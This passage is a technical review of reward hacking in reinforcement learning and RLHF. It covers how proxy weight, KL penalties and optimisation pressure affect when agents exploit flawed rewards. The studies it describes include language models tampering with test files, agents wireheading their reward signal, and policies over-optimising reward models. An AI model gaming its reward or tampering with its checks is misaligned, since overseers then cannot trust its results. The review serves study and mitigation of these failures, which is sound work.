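# Proxy reward weight and the onset of reward hacking: how over-optimisation scales and whether it can be predicted

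## What the proxy weight is and what counts as the onset of hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the available actions, and the policy's return is the total reward the agent can expect to earn by following it. When a language model is trained this way, the model is the policy, a whole answer to a prompt is the action, and a score for the answer is the reward.

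Designers rarely have a reward that expresses exactly what they want (the true reward), so they train on a measurable stand-in called a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is the score from a second model trained to predict human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common problem called over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while real quality improves for a time and then declines. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model really has improved on the proxy, but the proxy doesn't exactly match what the designers want. Reward hacking is the behaviour behind the decline, in which the agent gains proxy return by doing something that lowers true return.

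*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a household robot. The owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean, and values each room at 1. The proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic therefore scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If one battery charge lasts for either the attic or the other two rooms (an assumption that is not in the paper's example), the robot's best choice depends on how much weight the proxy gets.

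### The mixed objective

The proxy weight, w, is the share of the training reward that comes from the proxy:

training reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × proxy reward

Expected return is a sum of expected rewards, so the returns mix in the same proportions as the rewards. Cleaning the attic earns (1 − w) + w = 1 at every weight. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 2(1 − w), which is 1.2 at w = 0.4 and 0.8 at w = 0.6, so the two plans tie at w = 0.5.

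Some authors instead write the objective as "true + λ × proxy", which ranks policies in the same order when λ = w/(1 − w), or equivalently w = λ/(1 + λ). This is because dividing the mixed reward by (1 − w) gives true + [w/(1 − w)] × proxy, and dividing every policy's return by the same positive number does not change their order. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to λ of about 0.11, a weight of 0.5 to λ = 1 and a weight of 0.9 to λ = 9; a pure proxy, w = 1, has no finite λ. λ rises faster as w approaches 1. Going from w = 0.90 to 0.95 takes λ from 9 to 19, so a change that looks sudden on a plot against w can look gradual against λ.

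Neither number means much without the units of the two rewards. Rescaling the proxy from a 0–1 score to a 0–10 score makes its contribution to the total reward ten times as large at the same w, so a weight of 0.1 in one study may not be equivalent to 0.1 in another.

Developers commonly train language models on mixtures like this. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which one signal scores an answer's correctness and another its format, length or style. One of the paper's own training rewards is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × a brevity bonus for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). If correctness is the true reward and brevity the proxy, w is 0.1. Few experiments vary w, though. Most train on the proxy alone (w = 1) and vary something else.

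### Three dials that all count as "more pressure"

Raising the weight changes which policy is best under the training reward. More optimisation moves the agent closer to that policy, whatever the weight. Making the agent more capable changes which policies it can carry out. For example, a robot with a larger battery could clean all three rooms, which would remove the conflict between the attic and the kitchen. Increases in weight, optimisation and capability are all called pressure on the proxy, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the others.

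The plainest measure of optimisation is the number of training steps. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy. One samples outputs from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of how much likelier it has become, and averages:

KL = average of ln [probability under the trained policy ÷ probability under the starting policy]

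KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a model used to give an answer once in a thousand tries and now always gives it, its KL divergence from the original model is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still measures optimisation effort as a KL budget.

Best-of-N sampling optimises the proxy without training. The model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger N optimises the proxy more strongly, but the divergence from the starting model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. Many papers treat this upper bound as the actual value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence and finds cases where the exact divergence levels off as N grows.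 For example, if the starting model already gives the top-scoring answer one time in ten, even a very large N can only make that answer certain, which is a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and its results suggest that KL should not be used to compare optimisation across methods. It measured true return with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable gain or loss, though KL worked well as a measure within a single method. The paper also varied capability by comparing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. Size is a crude measure of capability, however, and *Optimizing the Score,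 Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a relevant distinction between the policies a method can represent and those a particular optimiser finds within its budget.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful answer scores +1.73 and the others −0.58. The scores would be the same if the successful answer's reward were 0.1 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the differences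 within the group.

### The KL penalty and the ratio w/β

Training often includes a KL penalty, a charge of β for every nat the policy moves from its start. With no true reward in the mixture, the objective is

w × proxy return − β × KL

Factoring out β leaves (w/β) × proxy return − KL. The policy that maximises this depends only on the ratio w/β, so doubling the weight has the same effect on it as halving β. *IncentRL* (2026) observes that, with a different penalty, multiplying the reward and the penalty strength by the same constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

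*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives a formula for the best policy, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With a weighted proxy, the multiplier is exp[(w/β) × proxy reward]. If a hack scores one proxy point more than an honest answer, and the starting model produces one hack for every thousand honest answers, the two become equally likely when w/β reaches ln 1000, about 6.9. This corresponds to w = 0.69 if β is 0.1, and w = 0.345 if β is 0.05.

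Once the true reward enters the mixture, the single ratio is no longer enough. The multiplier becomes exp[((1 − w)/β) × true reward + (w/β) × proxy reward]. Lowering β strengthens both rewards, while raising w strengthens the proxy reward and weakens the true reward. Sweeping the KL penalty is therefore equivalent to sweeping the proxy weight only when the reward is all proxy. Converting to λ also changes the penalty, because dividing the objective by 1 − w turns β into β/(1 − w). In practice the penalty may do less than the formula suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping the run early, since the gold score depended only on how much KL the policy had reached, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

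### Three onsets in one experiment

The onset of hacking can mean a proxy weight, a training step or an amount of optimisation. The critical weight is the proxy weight at which the preferred policy, or the policy learned by the end of training, switches to the hack. The onset step is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold, with the proxy weight held fixed. The hack rate is the fraction of sampled outputs that exploit the proxy. The peak is the amount of optimisation at which true return is highest.

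An example with invented numbers for the cleaning robot shows how far apart these can be. Suppose w is 0.6. The untrained robot finishes only one room on average on days when it attempts the bedroom and kitchen. With practice it learns to finish both, but while learning this it also discovers the attic.

| Training step | Days spent on the attic (hack rate) | Rooms cleaned per day (true return) | Training return at w = 0.6 |
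|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 5% | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 10% | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 30% | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 60% | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The training return rises throughout, so it does not reveal the hacking. True return peaks at step 200, when the robot hacks on only 10% of days. The onset step is 300 with a 25% threshold and 400 with a 50% threshold. The critical weight of 0.5 is not in the table because it comes from comparing finished policies across weights.

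The critical weight can mean the weight at which the preferred policy switches to hacking, or the weight at which the policy that training finally produces does. At w = 0.4, a fully trained robot gets the most reward from the bedroom and kitchen, 1.2 compared with 1 from the attic. An untrained robot that can manage only one of those two rooms gets 0.6 there and would get 1 in the attic. Training could therefore settle on the attic before the robot learns to manage both rooms. In that case the two critical weights differ, and a correct calculation of the first can fail to predict the second.

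Published thresholds vary too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) places the onset at a hack rate of 50%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) requires 25% in two successive evaluations, which put the onset near step 164 in a run whose true score had peaked near step 100. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires both the gap between the proxy and a clean reward and the frequency of the shortcut to pass their own thresholds. It takes the onset to be the step that comes up most often across 12 pairs of these thresholds. An onset step means little without its threshold, and two onset steps are comparable only if their thresholds match.

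### Two definitions of hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. In words, moving from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. The robot's attic-only proxy meets the condition. A proxy that paid for the attic and the bedroom would not, provided each room is either cleaned or left: no set of rooms could then earn more on the proxy and less in truth than another set.

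The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Hackability therefore cannot be used to locate a critical weight. The robot shows why at w = 0.1, far below the switch at 0.5. Cleaning the attic earns 1 in training and 1 in true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on 55% of days, and idling on the rest, earns 0.99 in training and 1.1 in true reward. The mixed reward and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite order, so the pair is hackable, even though the best policy in training at that weight also has the highest true return. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the test only to the policies that are optimal in training. They define a combined reward as exhibiting hacking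 when its best policies have strictly lower true return than some alternative that scores less in training. For the robot, hacking in this sense begins just above w = 0.5.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a standard is too strict to be useful if only a rescaled copy of the true reward can satisfy it. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour or the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time and the proxy is average speed, a sensible choice given how people normally drive. The trained vehicles blocked the on-ramps,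 so traffic on the motorway stayed fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. True reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,380. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this definition.

Comparing true performance with that of a reference policy gives a clear but lenient threshold for hacking. The robot in the table drops from 1.72 rooms a day to 1.05, but this does not count as hacking because it is still above the 1.00 at which it started. Both definitions miss exploits that raise the proxy score without lowering true performance. Wahi reports that a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate on a judge model's check of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored more highly, while precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

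Researchers hold four views of how the onset depends on the weight. The exchange-rate view is that hacking begins at a weight one can calculate beforehand from how much proxy return the hack gains and how much true return it loses. The scaling-curve view, which comes from Gao and colleagues, is that true return rises and falls along a smooth curve as optimisation increases, so measurements on part of the curve predict the rest. The delay view, for which Li and colleagues provide evidence, is that a lower weight delays the hack's takeover but does not reliably prevent it. The abrupt-onset view is that true return collapses suddenly at a point that differs between environments, and that in some environments it never collapses. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which five of nine settings produced hacking.

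## The view that hacking starts at a computable exchange rate

On the exchange-rate view, the proxy weight sets how much true return a unit of proxy return is worth, and hacking begins once the weighted gain in proxy return exceeds the loss in true return.

### At the optimum, more weight never helps the true objective

The case for this view starts with a short proof. Take two weights, written in the "true + λ × proxy" form as λ and a larger λ′. Let A be a best policy at λ and B a best policy at λ′, with true returns T and proxy returns P. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

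T(A) + λP(A) ≥ T(B) + λP(B)

T(B) + λ′P(B) ≥ T(A) + λ′P(A)

Adding the two lines cancels the true returns and leaves (λ′ − λ) × [P(B) − P(A)] ≥ 0, so B earns at least as much proxy return as A. The first line then gives T(A) − T(B) ≥ λ × [P(B) − P(A)] ≥ 0, so B earns no more true return than A. If training finds the exact optimum, raising the weight cannot raise true return or lower proxy return. The proof's only assumption about the environment is that the same policies are available at both weights.

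In a finite problem both returns move in jumps. The mixed return of any one policy, plotted against w, is a straight line from its true return at w = 0 to its proxy return at w = 1. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the best achievable value as the upper surface of all these lines, which is a chain of straight segments. One policy is best along each segment, so true and proxy return stay constant there. Where two segments meet, another policy takes over and both returns jump. The two policies tie at that point, which gives the exchange rate:

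w/(1 − w) = true return lost ÷ proxy return gained

Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 2 | below 1/3 |
| Compromise | 8 | 6 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Hack | 0 | 10 | above 2/3 |

Switching from honest to compromise loses 2 units of true return and gains 4 of proxy reward, a ratio of 0.5, so the optimal behaviour changes at w = 1/3. Switching from compromise to hack loses 8 and gains 4, a ratio of 2, so the next change comes at w = 2/3. Raising the weight from 0.34 to 0.66 would therefore leave the optimal behaviour unchanged, but raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 would reduce the true return to zero.

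The calculation has to include every policy that might be best. Comparing honest directly with hack gives a loss of 10 and a gain of 8, which puts the switch at w = 0.56. But at that weight the compromise earns about 6.9 and the other two earn about 5.6, so the agent would choose the compromise. Having an intermediate option does not guarantee a gradual decline, however. A compromise with returns of (5, 5) earns 5 at every weight, and honest or hack always earns more, so the agent would go straight from a true return of 10 to a true return of 0. The *Survey* gives a similar case, in which the owner of a mine wants to dig at a site with some of both minerals, but no weighting of the two minerals makes that site the best choice.

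### What a KL penalty changes

These switches are sharp because the optimum puts everything on one policy. With a KL penalty, the best policy instead spreads over many outputs according to the earlier exp(reward/β) formula, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces through work in control theory and reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. This is a convenient way to think about hacking, because the formula's rescaling step cancels when one divides the probability of the hack by the probability of the honest answer:

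odds of the hack = prior odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

Suppose the honest answer and the hack from the table are the only two outputs. At weight w, the hack earns 10w and the honest answer earns 10 − 8w, a difference of 18w − 10. If the starting model produces one hack for every thousand honest answers, the two become equally likely when 18w − 10 = β × ln 1000. With β = 1, this happens at w = 0.94, compared with 0.56 without a penalty.

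| β | 10% of outputs hack | 50% hack | 90% hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 | never |

The entries are the proxy weights at which the optimal policy reaches each hack rate. A weak penalty moves the switch slightly and leaves it almost as sharp as before. A strong penalty moves the switch to a higher weight and spreads it over a wide range of weights. With β above about 1.16, the hack rate never reaches 50%, even when the proxy is the entire reward. The critical weight can still be calculated, but only if the penalty strength and the starting model's hack rate are also known.

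The penalty also weakens the proof. The guarantee that true return never rises with w holds only for the unpenalised optimum. With a fixed β, the same argument shows only that proxy return minus true return never falls as w rises, and true return can still go up. For example, if the proxy is exactly twice the true reward, a higher w pushes the agent harder towards the same good answers, and the penalty holds it back less.

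### The geometry of the switch

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain both the jump between policies and the rise and fall of true return during training geometrically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. The explanation uses a policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

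A reward is then a direction in this space, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. Raising the proxy weight turns the direction from the true reward towards the proxy. The best policy stays at the same corner until, at some angle, it "snaps to a different endpoint". If the true and proxy rewards are perpendicular and of equal length, the tangent of the angle turned is w/(1 − w), the same ratio as in the exchange-rate formula. A weight of 0.5 turns the direction by 45 degrees, and a weight of 0.9 turns it by about 84 degrees.

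True return can also peak partway through a single run. An agent that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction, and true return rises as long as the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the agent hits a face of the solid, it can gain more proxy return only by sliding along that face, and this new direction may point away from the true reward. The agent changes direction again at each further face, and true return may start falling at any of these turns.

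Karwowski and colleagues tested this in thousands of small simulated environments, including grid worlds, cliff walks, trees and random networks of states. In each one they drew two random rewards, labelled one the true reward, and trained on mixtures of the form (1 − t) × true + t × other, so t is a proxy weight. They also varied how strongly the agent optimised each mixture. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions, the training rewards include an even mix of the true reward and a proxy, and the pure proxy. The paper reports the rise and fall for the pure proxy, which suggests that the pattern starts at a proxy weight between 0.5 and 1 in that environment.

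Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, but distance explained only 8% of the variation in the size of the drop and 12% of the variation in where the peak fell. This is roughly what one would expect from the exchange-rate formula, because the returns lost and gained depend on where the corners are as well as on the angle between the rewards. A designer who knows only that the proxy is "fairly close" to the true reward therefore cannot determine the critical weight.

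The paper does derive a rule for stopping training safely with limited information. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when

proxy return gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

where the distance is between the occupancy measures before and after a step. The left side is how efficiently the agent is still gaining proxy return. At θ = 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once a step gains less than half of what the same distance would have gained straight along the proxy's direction. Beyond that point, at least one reward within 30 degrees of the proxy would start to fall, and the designer can't rule out that it is the true one.

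The rule prevented a drop in every case the researchers tried, but it usually stopped long before the true reward was at risk. As a result, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the protection can disappear. Estimating occupancy measures is also slow and noisy in large environments.

### Do trained models switch where the calculation puts them?

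Everything so far concerns optimal policies or very small environments. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated a sharp threshold for language models trained with GRPO and then found it in practice, though they varied errors in the grader rather than a proxy weight. They defined J as the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model of GRPO, wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative. A positive J close to zero slows learning without changing the final result. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below it.

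The result also applies to proxy weights if the grader uses the proxy on a random fraction w of answers and checks the rest properly. Suppose the proxy accepts 20% of honest correct answers and 90% of hacks. Honest answers then pass at a rate of (1 − w) + 0.2w and hacks at a rate of 0.9w, so J reaches zero at w = 1/1.7, or about 0.59. The exchange-rate formula gives the same number, because a hack earns 1 unit less true reward and 0.7 units more proxy reward than an honest answer.

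*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a more gradual response. It subtracted a flat penalty from the reward whenever a detector caught the model tampering with its test files. As the penalty rose, the hack rate of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training task, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a set of LeetCode problems. The exchange-rate view could plausibly explain this gradual decline if each problem has its own break-even point, because averaging over many sharp switches can produce a smooth curve. Testing this explanation would require hack rates for individual problems at each penalty.

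### Tampering at four prices

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) is the most direct test of a break-even calculation. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the task reward, it received a "satiation" reward for relieving three simulated needs. One extra action reset all three needs at once, which earned the satiation reward without progress on the task. This is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and applied a penalty each time they used the reset. The two rewards had equal coefficients throughout, so w stayed at 0.5 and only the penalty varied.

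| Fee per reset | Seeds that solved the task | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Each seed is a separate training run with different random numbers. When Metoyer removed the reset action entirely, all 20 seeds solved the task.

Metoyer had calculated a break-even fee before running the three non-zero fees. On a smaller version of the grid, the optimal policy stops using the reset once the fee exceeds 0.0114. The trained agents changed their behaviour somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, a range that contains this number. So the calculation did come first, but Metoyer did not trust it. The registered forecast for a fee of 0.1 was that the agents would keep tampering and only 3 of 20 would solve the task. All 20 solved it. (Metoyer recorded the forecasts in files with digital fingerprints,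 though readers have to take the recording times on trust.)

This support is weaker than it first appears. The two fees on either side of the change differ tenfold, and Metoyer tested nothing in between. The small grid also left out one of the three needs, so the real break-even fee may be higher than 0.0114. More importantly, the optimal policy in the calculation solved the task at every fee. With no fee, it reset once at the start, gained about 0.012 of extra return and then went to the goal. The exchange rate therefore predicted one harmless reset, whereas the trained agents kept resetting and mostly never learned the task. Metoyer suspects that the frequent small rewards from resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

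An earlier formula in the same project did worse. It was meant to predict how many agents would "farm" the satiation reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. The formula multiplied the coefficient on the satiation reward, which is a proxy weight, by the relief available from the loop. Halving the coefficient, which takes w from 1/2 to 1/3, cut farming from 7 of 10 seeds to 3 of 10, whereas the formula predicted at most 1. In another setting, where the formula gave the same value as in the original, no seeds farmed.

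Whether PPO rescaled its learning signal to a standard size within each batch turned out to matter more. Across three coefficients, 27 of 60 seeds farmed with this rescaling, and none of 60 did without it. The exchange-rate formula has no term for this setting.

### Hacks that nobody has found

The main objection to the exchange-rate view is that the formula requires the returns of every hack, including ones nobody has found yet. Suppose someone finds a new hack in the three-policy example, with returns of (0, 20). Moving to it from the compromise loses 8 and gains 14, so the agent switches to hacking at about w = 0.36 instead of 0.67. If the new hack earned more than 22 on the proxy, the compromise would never be best and the agent would go straight from honest to hack. In either case, a designer who had calculated that w = 0.5 was safe would be wrong. The problem is worse with more capable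 agents because they exploit flawed rewards more, as Metoyer notes of earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues.

As the proxy return of the hack grows without limit, the critical weight falls to zero. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, make the same point about an agent that weighs completing a task against following a rule. For fixed weights, they calculate a "price", the task reward above which the agent breaks the rule more often than not. In their simulated example, the price under the best-fitting weights is 3.4 for a rule worth 2.5. As long as the task has any weight, a large enough reward will exceed the price. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a related result for agents trained on the observed reward alone. If tampering always earns the maximum reward and honest work always earns less, the optimal policy tampers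 in every state.

A KL penalty makes rare hacks harder to reach, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the starting model on the true objective. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors. They prove that, with such errors, loosening the penalty can make true performance arbitrarily high, but they warn that the errors in future rewards may not be light-tailed.

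Defenders of the exchange-rate view have a better reply, which is to cap the proxy. If no policy can earn more than a known maximum, the designer doesn't need a list of hacks. The first line of the proof at the start of this section gives

true return lost ≤ [w/(1 − w)] × (proxy cap − honest proxy return)

where the loss is the gap in true return between the honest policy and whatever policy is best at weight w. In the example, suppose the proxy can never exceed 20. At w = 0.1 the loss is at most 18/9 = 2, so the optimal policy keeps a true return of at least 8 out of 10, whatever hacks turn up later. The guarantee weakens quickly as the weight rises. At w = 0.5 it allows a loss of 18, which is no protection at all.

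Metoyer's satiation reward had a cap of this kind. No policy could collect more than 0.75 from it in an episode, however often it used the reset. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more than 0.75 in total, so abandoning the task could not be optimal on any of them. But PPO did not find the optimal policy. When the reset was free, it solved the task in only 2 of 80 seeds, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset.

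## The view that over-optimisation follows a smooth, measurable curve

Defenders of the scaling-curve view optimise against the proxy, measure true return at several points along the way and fit a curve that predicts the rest. They can do this even if nobody knows what the hacks look like, whereas the exchange-rate calculation needs the true and proxy returns of every hack in advance.

### Two curves for two methods

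This view comes from Gao and colleagues, who needed far more measurements of true reward than they could afford from human raters. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. The gold model is right by definition in this design, so any disagreement with it is an error in the proxy.

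In the main experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters optimised each proxy, either through best-of-N sampling or through reinforcement learning with PPO. The proxy was the entire reward and there was no KL penalty, so the proxy weight stayed at 1. What varied was how far the policy moved from its start. Gao and colleagues measured this as d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. They set the starting model's gold score to zero, scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, and found that two formulas fitted the results:

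best-of-N: true gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients and log is the natural logarithm. Earlier sections used β for the strength of the KL penalty, which this section calls b. A larger α means more improvement, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1 and its height is β times that value of d.

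The two curves fall at different speeds. The best-of-N gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as its peak. The reinforcement learning gain returns to zero at log d = α/β, about 2.7 times as far out as its peak. With invented best-of-N coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation, which takes choosing the best of about 147 answers per prompt. The gain disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Someone using best-of-N with these coefficients could easily overshoot the peak but would be unlikely to lose the whole gain.

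The first part of the curve has a theoretical basis. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the starting model's reward scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise that reward by more than √2 × σ × d, where σ describes the spread of the scores. This ceiling rises linearly with d. For the true reward, Mroueh subtracts a term proportional to KL, on the assumption that the proxy overestimates answers more as the policy moves further from the starting model. The resulting bound resembles the best-of-N formula, but it is only an upper limit, and its downward bend comes from the assumption about overestimation.

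Gao and colleagues explain the bend in a similar way. Suppose first that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward:

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

The fraction is one half when the variances are equal. This kind of noise slows the improvement but never reverses it, so something else must cause the decline. They think the main cause is that the optimised answers stop resembling those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

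### How well the curve predicts

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and extended it to the rest, but they chose its form after seeing the later data. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

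The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-N, α and β were both roughly linear in the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size, and β fell as the proxy grew. A designer who had measured several small proxies could therefore estimate the peak for a larger one trained in the same way.

Such an estimate is sensitive to small errors because the ratio α/β is in an exponent. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the reinforcement learning peak comes at d = 2.7, a KL of 7.4 nats. If β is 0.4, it comes at d = 4.5, a KL of 20 nats. A 20% error in β changes the KL at the peak by a factor of 2.7.

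The effect of the amount of training data was harder to model. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved the gold score, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round can be added together, splitting the run into k rounds adds β log k to the bracket in the reinforcement learning formula, which moves the peak k times as far out. They did not test this, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

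Their finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping fits this view well, since the penalty did not change the curve for true reward, though it did raise the proxy score at a given KL. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to its starting point but reduced exploration, and the paper argues that a penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as one would expect if the weaker penalty had let the policy move past the peak in true reward.

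### Training without a separate reward model

A similar curve appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss function includes a penalty strength that plays the role of b. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

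Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-N form, fitted about equally well, so these results support a smooth rise and fall but don't establish the curve's exact shape.

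Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the two policies peaked at almost the same KL. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its start at the same penalty and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed when they varied the policy. In DPO the same network is both the policy and an implicit reward model, so making it larger changes both.

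Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the small number of answers that the preference data covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data compares the first two twice, with each winning once. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever those two answers are equally likely. A model can achieve this by giving each of them half the time, or by always giving the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial environment with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences outside the data.

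### How far the preference data can take the policy

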